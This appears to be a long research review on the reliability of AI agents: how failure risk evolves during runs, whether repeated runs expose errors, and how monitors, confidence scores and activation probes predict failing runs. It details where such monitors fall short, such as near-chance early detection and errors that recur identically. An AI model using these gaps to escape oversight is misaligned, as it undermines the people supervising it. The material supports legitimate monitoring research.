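Running the same task twice helps to separate the two explanations. In the example above, the chance that two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed is 66% if the task is easy (0.81 × 0.81) and 6% if it is hard (0.25 × 0.25). The average is 36%, the same as the success rate of a single run on four-hour tasks. The two rates match because, if risk is constant within each task, a failure is as likely in two two-hour runs as in one four-hour run.

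If risk rises within each task, the later hours are more dangerous, so two two-hour runs are together as dangerous as one run of less than four hours. If risk falls, the equivalent single run is longer than four hours. In Zhao's model, the equivalent run is 2^(1/*k*) times as long as each shorter run, or about 2.8 hours for *k* = 2 and 6.3 hours for *k* = 0.6. Agreement between runs therefore contains information about *k* that the ordinary curve lacks.

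The method assumes that the two runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Interpreting *k* as a change in risk during a run also requires assuming that the first two hours of a four-hour task are as hard as a complete two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

The prefix assumption could easily be wrong. A longer programming task might involve a larger codebase, which the agent has to understand from the start. Longer tasks would then fail more often, and risk would wrongly appear to rise during a run.

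Researchers usually can't detect the mistake from final results alone. As long as success declines with task length, they can draw one survival curve through all the points and treat each short task as the start of a longer one. To find out whether short tasks really do match the start of longer ones, they have to check runs partway through.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on chains of small calculations. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the previous result by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. Starting from 2, for example, it might multiply by 3 and add 1 to get 7. It reports every result, so a program can find the first mistake. Each 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task.

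Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48, even though those first 24 calculations were the same. The model did worse in the longer version on 65 problems, better on 17, and the same on 18.

Three more comparisons on new problems showed drops of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 percentage points. In the second, almost all of the drop came in the last few shared steps. Runs that were correct up to step 18 failed in the next six steps 1.8% of the time if the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% of the time if it continued to step 48.

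Longer tasks differ in two ways, because the model has to read longer lists and report more results. To separate these, Zhao also gave the model lists of 48 numbers but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more results lowered it by only 1.3, which could be chance. (These add up to more than the total drop of 9.5 points because the sentence that asked for only 24 results seemed to raise accuracy by 3.3.)

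The longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt, so this is not the familiar problem of models missing information in very long texts. The model may have used entries from the wrong positions in the lists. In one experiment, 74 of 100 first errors on steps 19 to 24 of the longer task fit a slip of one or two positions. But all the results are single digits, so many wrong answers would fit by chance. In a larger set of errors, 68% fit a slip of one or two positions, but 38% fit a slip of five or six. The longer lists also made the model write more, which could have caused errors too.

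The effect was larger on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps. About half of the drop came from the longer lists and about a third from asking for more results. Some of the drop came from runs that ended without a readable answer (69 of 800 at the longer length). If all 69 had been right on the first 48 steps, the drop would still have been at least 22.8 points.

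So the prefix assumption failed on both models. Risk within a run can also be measured without that assumption. If a run's average risk per step never rises, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. On Qwen3-8B, the share of fully correct runs fell short of that minimum by 49 to 64 percentage points. On gpt-oss-20b, with 96 steps, it fell short by 13 points.

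This is strong evidence that risk rose within runs on at least some of the problems, though not necessarily on most of them or at every step. Self-conditioning on wrong results can't explain the rise, because only the first wrong result in each run counts.

The later steps were not harder in themselves. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct result of step 24 as the starting number. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per six steps, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. Splitting the work removed the extra risk, much as it did in the million-step Tower of Hanoi run. In practice, someone would have to make sure the intermediate result was correct.

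These results come from two fairly small models on one artificial task without tools, so we can't apply the numbers to an agent that fixes software. But the results show that a model can become less reliable at steps it can already do, simply because those steps are part of a longer task.

### Another look at METR's data

Zhao also applied the repeated-run method to METR's public results, using an older release with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the estimates mostly pointed to a rising risk. The 95% interval excluded a constant or falling risk for all five models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. For GPT-5 in the newer release, the estimate of *k* was about 2.2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8. The earlier Weibull fits to the same kind of data had suggested 0.6.

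The result depends on which data go into it:

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people actually completed against the clock | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row matters because runs launched together might share a technical fault, which would make them agree more often and falsely suggest a rising risk. The third row is more worrying because, in the newer release, the evidence for a rising risk disappears when the tasks whose human times are estimates are excluded. Zhao could not establish why.

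None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that any model's risk of failure falls as a run goes on. The risk could still fall, but these results remove much of the support for Ord's later view.

The evidence for a rising risk also depends on the prefix assumption. In Zhao's experiments, that assumption failed in a way that makes *k* look too large. Long tasks in METR's collection may be harder from the first minute, and Zhao accepts that the data fit this explanation equally well. A supervisor therefore can't use METR's curve to decide whether to watch an agent more closely at the start of a job or near the end.

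Collecting better data would not take much more work, because many benchmarks already run each task several times. Zhao suggests also recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and including tasks of different lengths that start the same way. This is easier for chains of sums than for software bugs.

### Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

A similar selection effect occurs when a model writes out its reasoning, but it makes risk appear to rise. Researchers often report that accuracy falls when models reason for very long, and some conclude that the models abandon correct answers. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that the decline can result from which runs are still unfinished at that length.

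Suppose a model is working on four problems in separate runs and currently has the right answer to three. Two of those three runs then finish. One of the two remaining runs has the right answer, so accuracy among unfinished runs has fallen from 75% to 50%. No answer changed, but the runs on easy problems finished first and are no longer counted.

To measure this, Zhou and colleagues ran models on competition math problems from MATH-500. Every 512 tokens, they made a separate copy of the run answer immediately while the original continued. They could then compare the same unfinished runs at two points and split any change in accuracy into a part that comes from changed answers and a part that comes from runs finishing. The table gives both parts in percentage points for the stretch from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

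| Model | Accuracy among unfinished runs | Due to changed answers | Due to runs finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, answers improved on average in the runs that were still going. Accuracy among unfinished runs still fell in five of the models, because the runs that finished early were more often correct. The pattern is less certain for very long reasoning. When the smallest model could write up to 16,384 tokens, changes to its answers again raised accuracy by about 8 points between 4,096 tokens and the limit, but the 95% interval ran from −4 to +22.

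Models sometimes abandon a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points where the smallest model had the right answer partway through its reasoning. They let it continue four times from each point, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

The model was also good at recovering from a planted mistake. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time if it had to answer at once, but 94% of the time if it could keep reasoning, almost the same as without the false correction. This fits the earlier finding that models are less vulnerable to their own mistakes when they can think before answering.

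Stopping long reasoning early would correct few answers, at least for small models on mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated that if someone who knew the solutions stopped every run at the best moment, accuracy would rise by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model, although the runs would use 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical stopping rules they tried both improved accuracy and saved tokens.

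## Do models fail the same way each time?

The simplest way to check an agent's result is to run the task again, but this can only expose errors that vary between runs. Suppose the billing agent attributes the wrong tax to the rounding function. If it attributes the wrong tax to the currency conversion on a second run, at least one explanation is probably wrong, and the company knows to look more closely. But if it gives the rounding function as the cause in ten more runs, the company will become more confident, even if the explanation is false.

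### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically, like "a hot mess". They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much has bias, and one that shows a different weight each time has variance. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if the errors cancel out on average.

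Suppose a model answers a question with four options 100 times and gets it wrong 60 times. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The squared distance from the correct answer is then 0 when the model is right and 2 when it is wrong, so the average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

If every wrong answer is option B, the average answer has 0.4 on the right option and 0.6 on B. Bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, which leaves 0.48 for variance. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, which leaves 0.72.

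| | Always the same wrong option | Three wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 + 20 + 20 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Incoherence | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that a second run contradicts a wrong answer | 40% | 80% |
| Most common answer | Wrong | Right |

In this example, the variance equals the chance that two runs give different answers, so it is a suitable measure of what repeated runs can reveal. But high incoherence may only mean that the model usually gets the question right, because the variance also counts differences between right and wrong answers. In the first column, incoherence is 40% even though the model makes the same mistake every time it fails. If it made that mistake in just 1 of 100 runs, incoherence would be 99%.

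### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions, fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and answering questions about how a model would behave in situations such as being shut down. They collected at least 30 attempts per task. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance on those questions comes from the prompt rather than chance.

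Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, on the software bugs, with the number of actions. On those bugs, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher. The researchers say the pattern holds for all tasks and models, but they left out sets of multiple-choice safety questions that showed no noticeable trend.

Models also reason for longer on harder questions, and they were less accurate on them. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the longer one. Another critic has suggested that this may have little to do with the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to support more of the answer options than a short one.

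Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is struggling than the cause of its scattered errors. Either way, an unusually long run seems worth retrying.

The results for model size are mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

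Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the result on easy questions. If the key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer appears to make the same error every time, and this would happen more often with better models. Hägele and colleagues assumed that the keys contained no mistakes.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it rarely makes mistakes. Such a model might still pursue harmful goals competently.

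Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any goal the model had not been trained to pursue would vary from run to run. He made an exception for models whose training rewarded the wrong goal.

They also disagree about size. RobertM argues that in most experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. Sohl-Dickstein counters that incoherence clearly rose with capability in two of three settings. But neither of those two settings involved repeated runs of a language model:

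- In one, 15 people took part in a survey in which some ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by how well a single goal explained their behaviour.
- In the other, small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The researchers turned off random sampling and compared runs from different starting points, so a second run from the same point would have repeated the same error exactly.

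That leaves only the mixed results from language models as evidence on what repetition can detect. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model size "inconsistent" and say the link with longer tasks is their most robust finding. RobertM does not dispute that link.

One of the researchers also conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, since the study did not measure whether the errors within a single run were consistent with each other. An agent can spend 50 steps consistently pursuing one mistaken idea, then pursue a different one in the next run. A supervisor who watched only one of these runs would think the agent's behavior looked sensible.

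### Failing every time, but differently

METR's data seem to point the other way. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated runs by AI system and task, and found that in 83% of the groups the system either always succeeded or always failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the system and the length of the task. Zhao used this kind of agreement to estimate how risk changes during a run.

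Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can explain the extra agreement between runs without one run influencing another. GPT-5, for example, always solved some of METR's tasks of around two hours and never solved others. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites a similar figure from Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools, where 22.5% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

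A model can fail a task every time but in different ways, so high agreement on success or failure is compatible with scattered errors. If the model in the earlier example were wrong in all 100 attempts, with its answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, METR's method would count this as a unanimous failure. Yet two runs would give different answers 67% of the time, and incoherence would be 33%. Also, many of the unanimous sets in METR's data are successes, which contribute nothing to a measure of error.

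Agents seem to fail in varied ways. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared repeated runs on simulated customer-service tasks. On one measure of similarity, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs only 0.40. Even on tasks the agent never solved, though, its actions were moderately consistent across runs.

Rerunning a failed task will often produce another failure, but comparing the two may still reveal that something is wrong. The comparison has to be between the answers or actions themselves. The software-bug part of *The Hot Mess of AI* records only which tests the code passes, so a test that fails in every run counts as pure bias, even if the agent wrote completely different code each time.

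### What extra runs catch, and what they cost

If a wrong answer recurs with probability *q*, the chance that *n* further runs all repeat it is *qⁿ*. In the example with three wrong options, *q* is 0.2, so two further runs would both repeat the error 4% of the time. With a single wrong option, *q* is 0.6, and it takes six further runs to bring that chance below 5%. At *q* = 0.95 it takes 59 runs, and if the error occurs every time, no number of runs is enough.

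Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested majority voting with agents that search documents to answer questions. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times. Taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points over a single run. Mehta attributes the small gain to the same errors recurring across runs, because an early wrong action often commits the agent to a wrong path.

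Using disagreement as a warning worked better. When Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each answered only if all three of their own runs agreed, 87% to 88% of their answers were right, a gain of 6 to 14 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was only about 1 point.

On Mehta's figures, GPT-5 would give 796 right and 204 wrong answers to 1,000 questions if it ran once on each. If it had to get the same answer in three runs, it would give 486 right and 66 wrong answers and withhold the other 448. This rule stops about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also withholds 310 that would have been right, and somebody has to check all 448. Three runs also cost three times as much as one. That was only about 3 to 15 cents per question here, but it could be a lot for an agent that works for hours.

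Monitors can avoid some false alarms by ignoring harmless differences between runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but gave them different inputs. They were right 90.2% of the time when the order was highly consistent and 61.2% when it was not. Differences in the inputs had no clear relationship with success.

Errors that recur every time are a harder problem, and larger models don't seem to make fewer of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) counted an error as consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer to a factual question in its standard response and in 15 random samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A detector that compares repeated answers did no better than chance on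 consistent errors. If this pattern holds for agents, comparing runs will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Checking answers with a different model may catch errors that rerunning the same model would miss. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a second model may be a less independent check than this figure suggests.

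Comparing runs also requires a task that can safely be done more than once. The billing company can give three agents separate copies of its code and compare their fixes before installing one, but it can't let all three send a customer the same refund. If an agent deletes a database, comparing its decision with another agent's won't restore the data. For actions like these, the company would have to compare the agents' plans beforehand or rely on a monitor that watches the single run.

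## Can a monitor tell partway through that a run will fail?

If an agent can't safely repeat its work, something has to catch a failure during the run. An automatic monitor can detect a mistake the agent has already made or predict a later failure. Detection can be as simple as checking whether every test now crashes, but prediction has to rely on something else, such as the difficulty of the bug.

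The way runs break down limits how well any monitor can predict failure. Suppose the billing agent gets each of 50 steps right with probability 0.99 and never repairs a mistake. It fails in 39.5% of runs, but only 22.2% have gone wrong by step 25. A perfect detector at that point would find 56% of the runs that eventually fail. It could not distinguish the other 44% from runs that will succeed, because they are still on track, so its AUROC would be 0.78. At step 5, only 12% of the runs that eventually fail have gone wrong, and the best possible AUROC is 0.56. A low AUROC early in a run may therefore mean that few of the failing runs have gone wrong yet.

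Other kinds of breakdown are easier for a monitor to predict. If early mistakes cause later ones, the first mistake warns of more. A gradual decline, like the one on the SymPy bug, gives the monitor more time to react if something visible changes. If a task is too hard for the agent, a monitor can predict failure from the task description before the run starts.

### Confidence halfway through a search

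One obvious signal is the agent's own confidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues tested this signal with five open models that answered hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. At each step, the agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the model's token probabilities.

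At the end of a run, stated confidence separated wrong answers from right ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help. Stopping every run with a stated confidence below 90 at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the stopped runs would have been failures, barely more than the 62% among all runs.

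Li and colleagues think the main reason is that agents keep changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for ambassadors, with a confidence of 70 and then 65. It switched to Nobel laureates at 60, then combined the two clues at 55, which led it to the right person. Its confidence was lowest just before it found him because the earlier scores were for searches it then abandoned.

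The researchers searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one change of direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence was almost uncorrelated with the final result just before the last change, but moderately correlated with it five steps after. This held for easy, medium and hard questions. However, steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the changes of direction may not be why early confidence is uninformative.

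The wording of the prompt is another possible reason. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, rather than whether the final answer would be right. They also tried two prompts about whether the current path would lead to the right answer, but the scores were again poor until near the end. They tested these two prompts on only one model.

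Confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through a run. Li and colleagues suggest that agents change direction less often on these tasks because their commands alter files, which makes it harder to start again. The billing agent's job is more like these tasks than like a web search.

In a small trial with one agent and one set of questions, an outside monitor predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence midway through a run, but worse at the end. The monitor, GLM-5.1, read BrowseComp runs by an older model, GLM-4.7, and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, it scored 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. At the end, the monitor scored 0.806 and the stated confidence scored 0.933.

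### Hard tasks and failing runs

All these AUROCs compare runs on different questions, so part of each score may come from recognising hard questions. This effect can be large. On the two Django bugs from the first section, a monitor with no access to the runs scored 0.90 with runs from both bugs pooled, but 0.50 within each bug.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for the same effect in three public collections, totaling about 154,000 runs, in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared in an ordinary AUROC came from different tasks or different agents, so a monitor's score barely depends on whether it can tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. The table shows results for a monitor that followed coding runs by three Llama 3 models.

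| Information available | AUROC across all tasks | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| No turns, only how often the agent fails the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On 67,074 runs by a much stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder, the within-task score was still about 0.50 after 20 turns. The researchers also tested other people's published monitors. One of them, EarlyEval, had an ordinary AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task score was between 0.45 and 0.52 during the first five steps.

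The low early scores have two plausible causes. Some failures haven't happened yet, as in the calculation for the billing agent. Others have happened but look like ordinary work, as in many of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues traced.

Failures also seem harder to predict in stronger agents. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50, or chance level, for the two strongest. The models differ in many other ways, so capability may not be the cause. If it is, monitors that work on today's agents may work less well on stronger future ones.

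Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then asked how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs early to help. They replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different bugs the agent solved. They simulated monitors that raised alarms after five turns and set each monitor's accuracy themselves. Stopping runs increased the number of solved bugs only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 after five turns. Choosing which bugs to try first helped far more than stopping runs early. An agent that started with the bugs another model had found easiest, relative to the tokens they required, solved up to 3.5 times as many as one that took the bugs in turn.

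These thresholds apply when an agent can drop one bug and move on to an easier one, not when a company needs a particular bug fixed. The replay also counts only tokens and solved bugs, so it leaves out other benefits of a monitor, such as stopping an agent from deleting a customer database.

One published method checked runs at a fixed fraction of their length, which can give a monitor information it would not have in practice. A live monitor has no way to identify when a run is 25% complete, because the run's total length is not yet known. If an evaluation checks every run at that point, the number of steps so far reveals the total length, and failed runs tend to be longer. When the researchers checked that method after a fixed number of turns instead, its ordinary AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

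### Can a weak monitor still save money?

Some monitors save money with AUROCs of about 0.6, because they stop only the few runs with the highest risk scores. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple condition for when this works. Let *g* be the share of spending that the monitor avoids by stopping runs, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original spending, and *r* the share of successful runs that it stops by mistake. The cost per solved task then changes by a factor of

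(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

so the monitor pays for itself only if *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. If it avoids 10% of spending, costs 1% and stops 5% of the successes, each solved task becomes about 4% cheaper.

Their monitor, StopLoss, consists of five small language models that read the agent's last three steps and estimate the risk of failure. Each check costs about $0.0002. The researchers compared StopLoss with leading models that read the same steps, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, which has longer software tasks.

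| Tasks | Agent | Monitor | Failures stopped | Successes stopped by mistake | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.2% | 8.2% | +116.8% |
| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 32.3% | 4.3% | +34.7% |
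| Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |
| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 31.1% | 4.7% | −26.5% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate monitor in the study. It avoided 16% of the spending on the Verified runs but added 45% in fees. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than the runs it monitored. On the more expensive Pro runs, Opus 5 saved nearly as much as StopLoss and stopped fewer successful runs, so an expensive monitor can be worth using when the runs themselves are expensive.

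StopLoss's 4.5% saving on the Verified tasks comes from stopping just 6 of 119 failures. On the Pro tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss cut total spending by about 45%, but it also stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Cost per solved task still improved, but judging the result by that measure means assuming that the company can replace the lost fixes at the same price. The result may not be an improvement for a company that needed those 40 fixes.

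### Training a monitor to recognise a bad run

Monitors usually learn from finished runs, and the simplest method labels every step of a failed run as a failure. This teaches the monitor to recognise hard tasks, since most failures come from them. It also mislabels sensible early steps that also appear in successful runs.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, address the first problem with a small monitor called FailFast. Its input is the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. Part of its training uses pairs of runs on the same bug, one failed and one successful, at about the same stage. It learns to give the failed run the higher risk score, which it can't do from the bug's difficulty because both runs are on the same bug. It also learns to estimate how many of the originally failing tests the agent's unfinished fix already passes.

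The researchers trained FailFast on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on 100 other bugs, with that agent and three others. When they set it to stop about 5% of successful runs by mistake, it caught 23% to 35% of failures and saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens. After accounting for the fixes lost by stopping successful runs, the agents used roughly 11% to 16% fewer tokens per solved bug. On Qwen3.6-27B, a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4% of tokens, compared with 20.4% for FailFast.

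Much of this skill still seems to come from the bug report. At the same limit on false alarms, versions of the monitor trained without the agent's recent steps caught 22.8% of failures by Qwen3.6-27B, while the full version caught 30.5%. For the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 39.0% and 39.8%. The recent steps mattered more at a looser limit of 15% false alarms, where they raised the share of Qwen3.6-27B's failures caught from 44.9% to 58.1%. FailFast also raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, so its success doesn't contradict the near-chance scores that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found early in runs.

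*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mislabelling of early steps. In each failed run, a language model looks for the first serious error that the agent never corrects, and only the steps from that error onward count as failing. In one run, an agent had to set a date in January 2030, but at step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years. The monitor's risk score crossed the alarm threshold at that step, and the agent continued until it reached its 30-step limit.

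With this training, the monitors stopped 28% of successful runs, down from about 90%. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the new labels, because both versions raised an alarm at a risk of 0.5, and a monitor trained on fewer steps labelled as failing will generally give lower scores. A fairer comparison would choose thresholds at which both versions stop the same number of successful runs, then count the failures each one catches. The labels are also uncertain, although the model's choice of key step was within one step of a human's in 80% of 150 runs.

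When Pan and colleagues allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the best versions caught roughly a fifth of failures, and at 20% they caught a little over 40%. An alarm counted only if it came at or after the key step, so these figures measure how well the monitors detect errors already made and provide little evidence of how well they predict failures.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. Its monitor sorts each step into one of a few categories and updates its estimate of the risk of failure as the run continues. With a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The monitor can be set to predict further ahead, which gave earlier warnings but made it miss more failures on some benchmarks.

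PrefixGuard uses data from 39 models and many tasks, split into training and test sets by run. Runs of the same task could therefore appear in both sets, and the monitor may have learned which tasks and models tend to fail. It could do much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Huang and colleagues also checked customer-service runs against five fixed rules for using the company's tools. They found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. A check like this doesn't require predicting whether a run will fail, and it can catch errors that the final result doesn't show.

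### Probes of internal activity

A model's activations may reveal more about whether a run will fail than the text of the run does. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, in this case whether the run will fail. It needs access to the activations, which most companies don't give their customers.

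Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models shopped in WebShop or followed recipes to craft items in a text game. The probes could predict failure after the model's first action, when a monitor that used only outward behaviour was barely better than chance. Using the probes to stop runs at any of the first six rounds saved 25% to 60% of tokens when the target was to keep 90% of successful runs, and 14% to 45% when the target was 95%.

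After one action, a model has read the whole task but done almost nothing, so the probes may mostly be detecting how hard the task is. Ruan and colleagues tested the probes on tasks that were not in the training data. This rules out memorisation as an explanation, but a probe can still detect that a new recipe is long or unusual.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found support for this explanation in two larger models that fixed software bugs. Their probes' within-task AUROC averaged only about 0.51 for both models. Probes could identify the code project almost perfectly from the activations, but the activations contained very little information about whether a particular run would fail. The test may have missed a weak signal, because for one of the models it could reliably detect only AUROCs of about 0.55 or more.

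The two studies used different models and tasks, so the small models may carry a signal that the larger ones lack. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so they could settle this by calculating within-task scores.

### When an alarm makes things worse

Even a correct alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted that a run would fail, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context. On questions that require facts from several documents, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38%. The other two agents did no better with these interventions, and did worse in most versions of the test.

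Vasudev and colleagues explain this with three quantities. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and *d* the share of successes that interruptions ruin. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

so interrupting helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, interruptions rescued 12% of its failures and ruined 56% of its successes. The formula gives a gain of 10.7 points and a loss of 6.2. If an agent with the same *r* and *d* failed only 40% of the time, its success rate would fall by 29 points.

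The critic may have been less accurate than its AUROC suggests. The score comes from only 21 test tasks and doesn't compare runs of the same task. One agent succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random moments. The critic's timing was hardly better than chance.

A better critic would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that interrupting only the runs that were certain to fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points, because most of those runs would still have failed after the interruption. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer and abandoned it.

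Advice may also be more likely to hurt stronger agents. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave feedback during coding runs. The feedback raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

They had more success with stopping the run and starting a new one. The new run doesn't see the old reasoning, but it can inspect the old code changes and apply them if they look useful. With FailFast set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens. When the new run had no access to the old changes, the success rate was only 66.8%. Access to the old changes also made false alarms less harmful. Of the runs that would have succeeded but were stopped by FailFast, 9% failed after a restart with the old changes, compared with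 28% without them.
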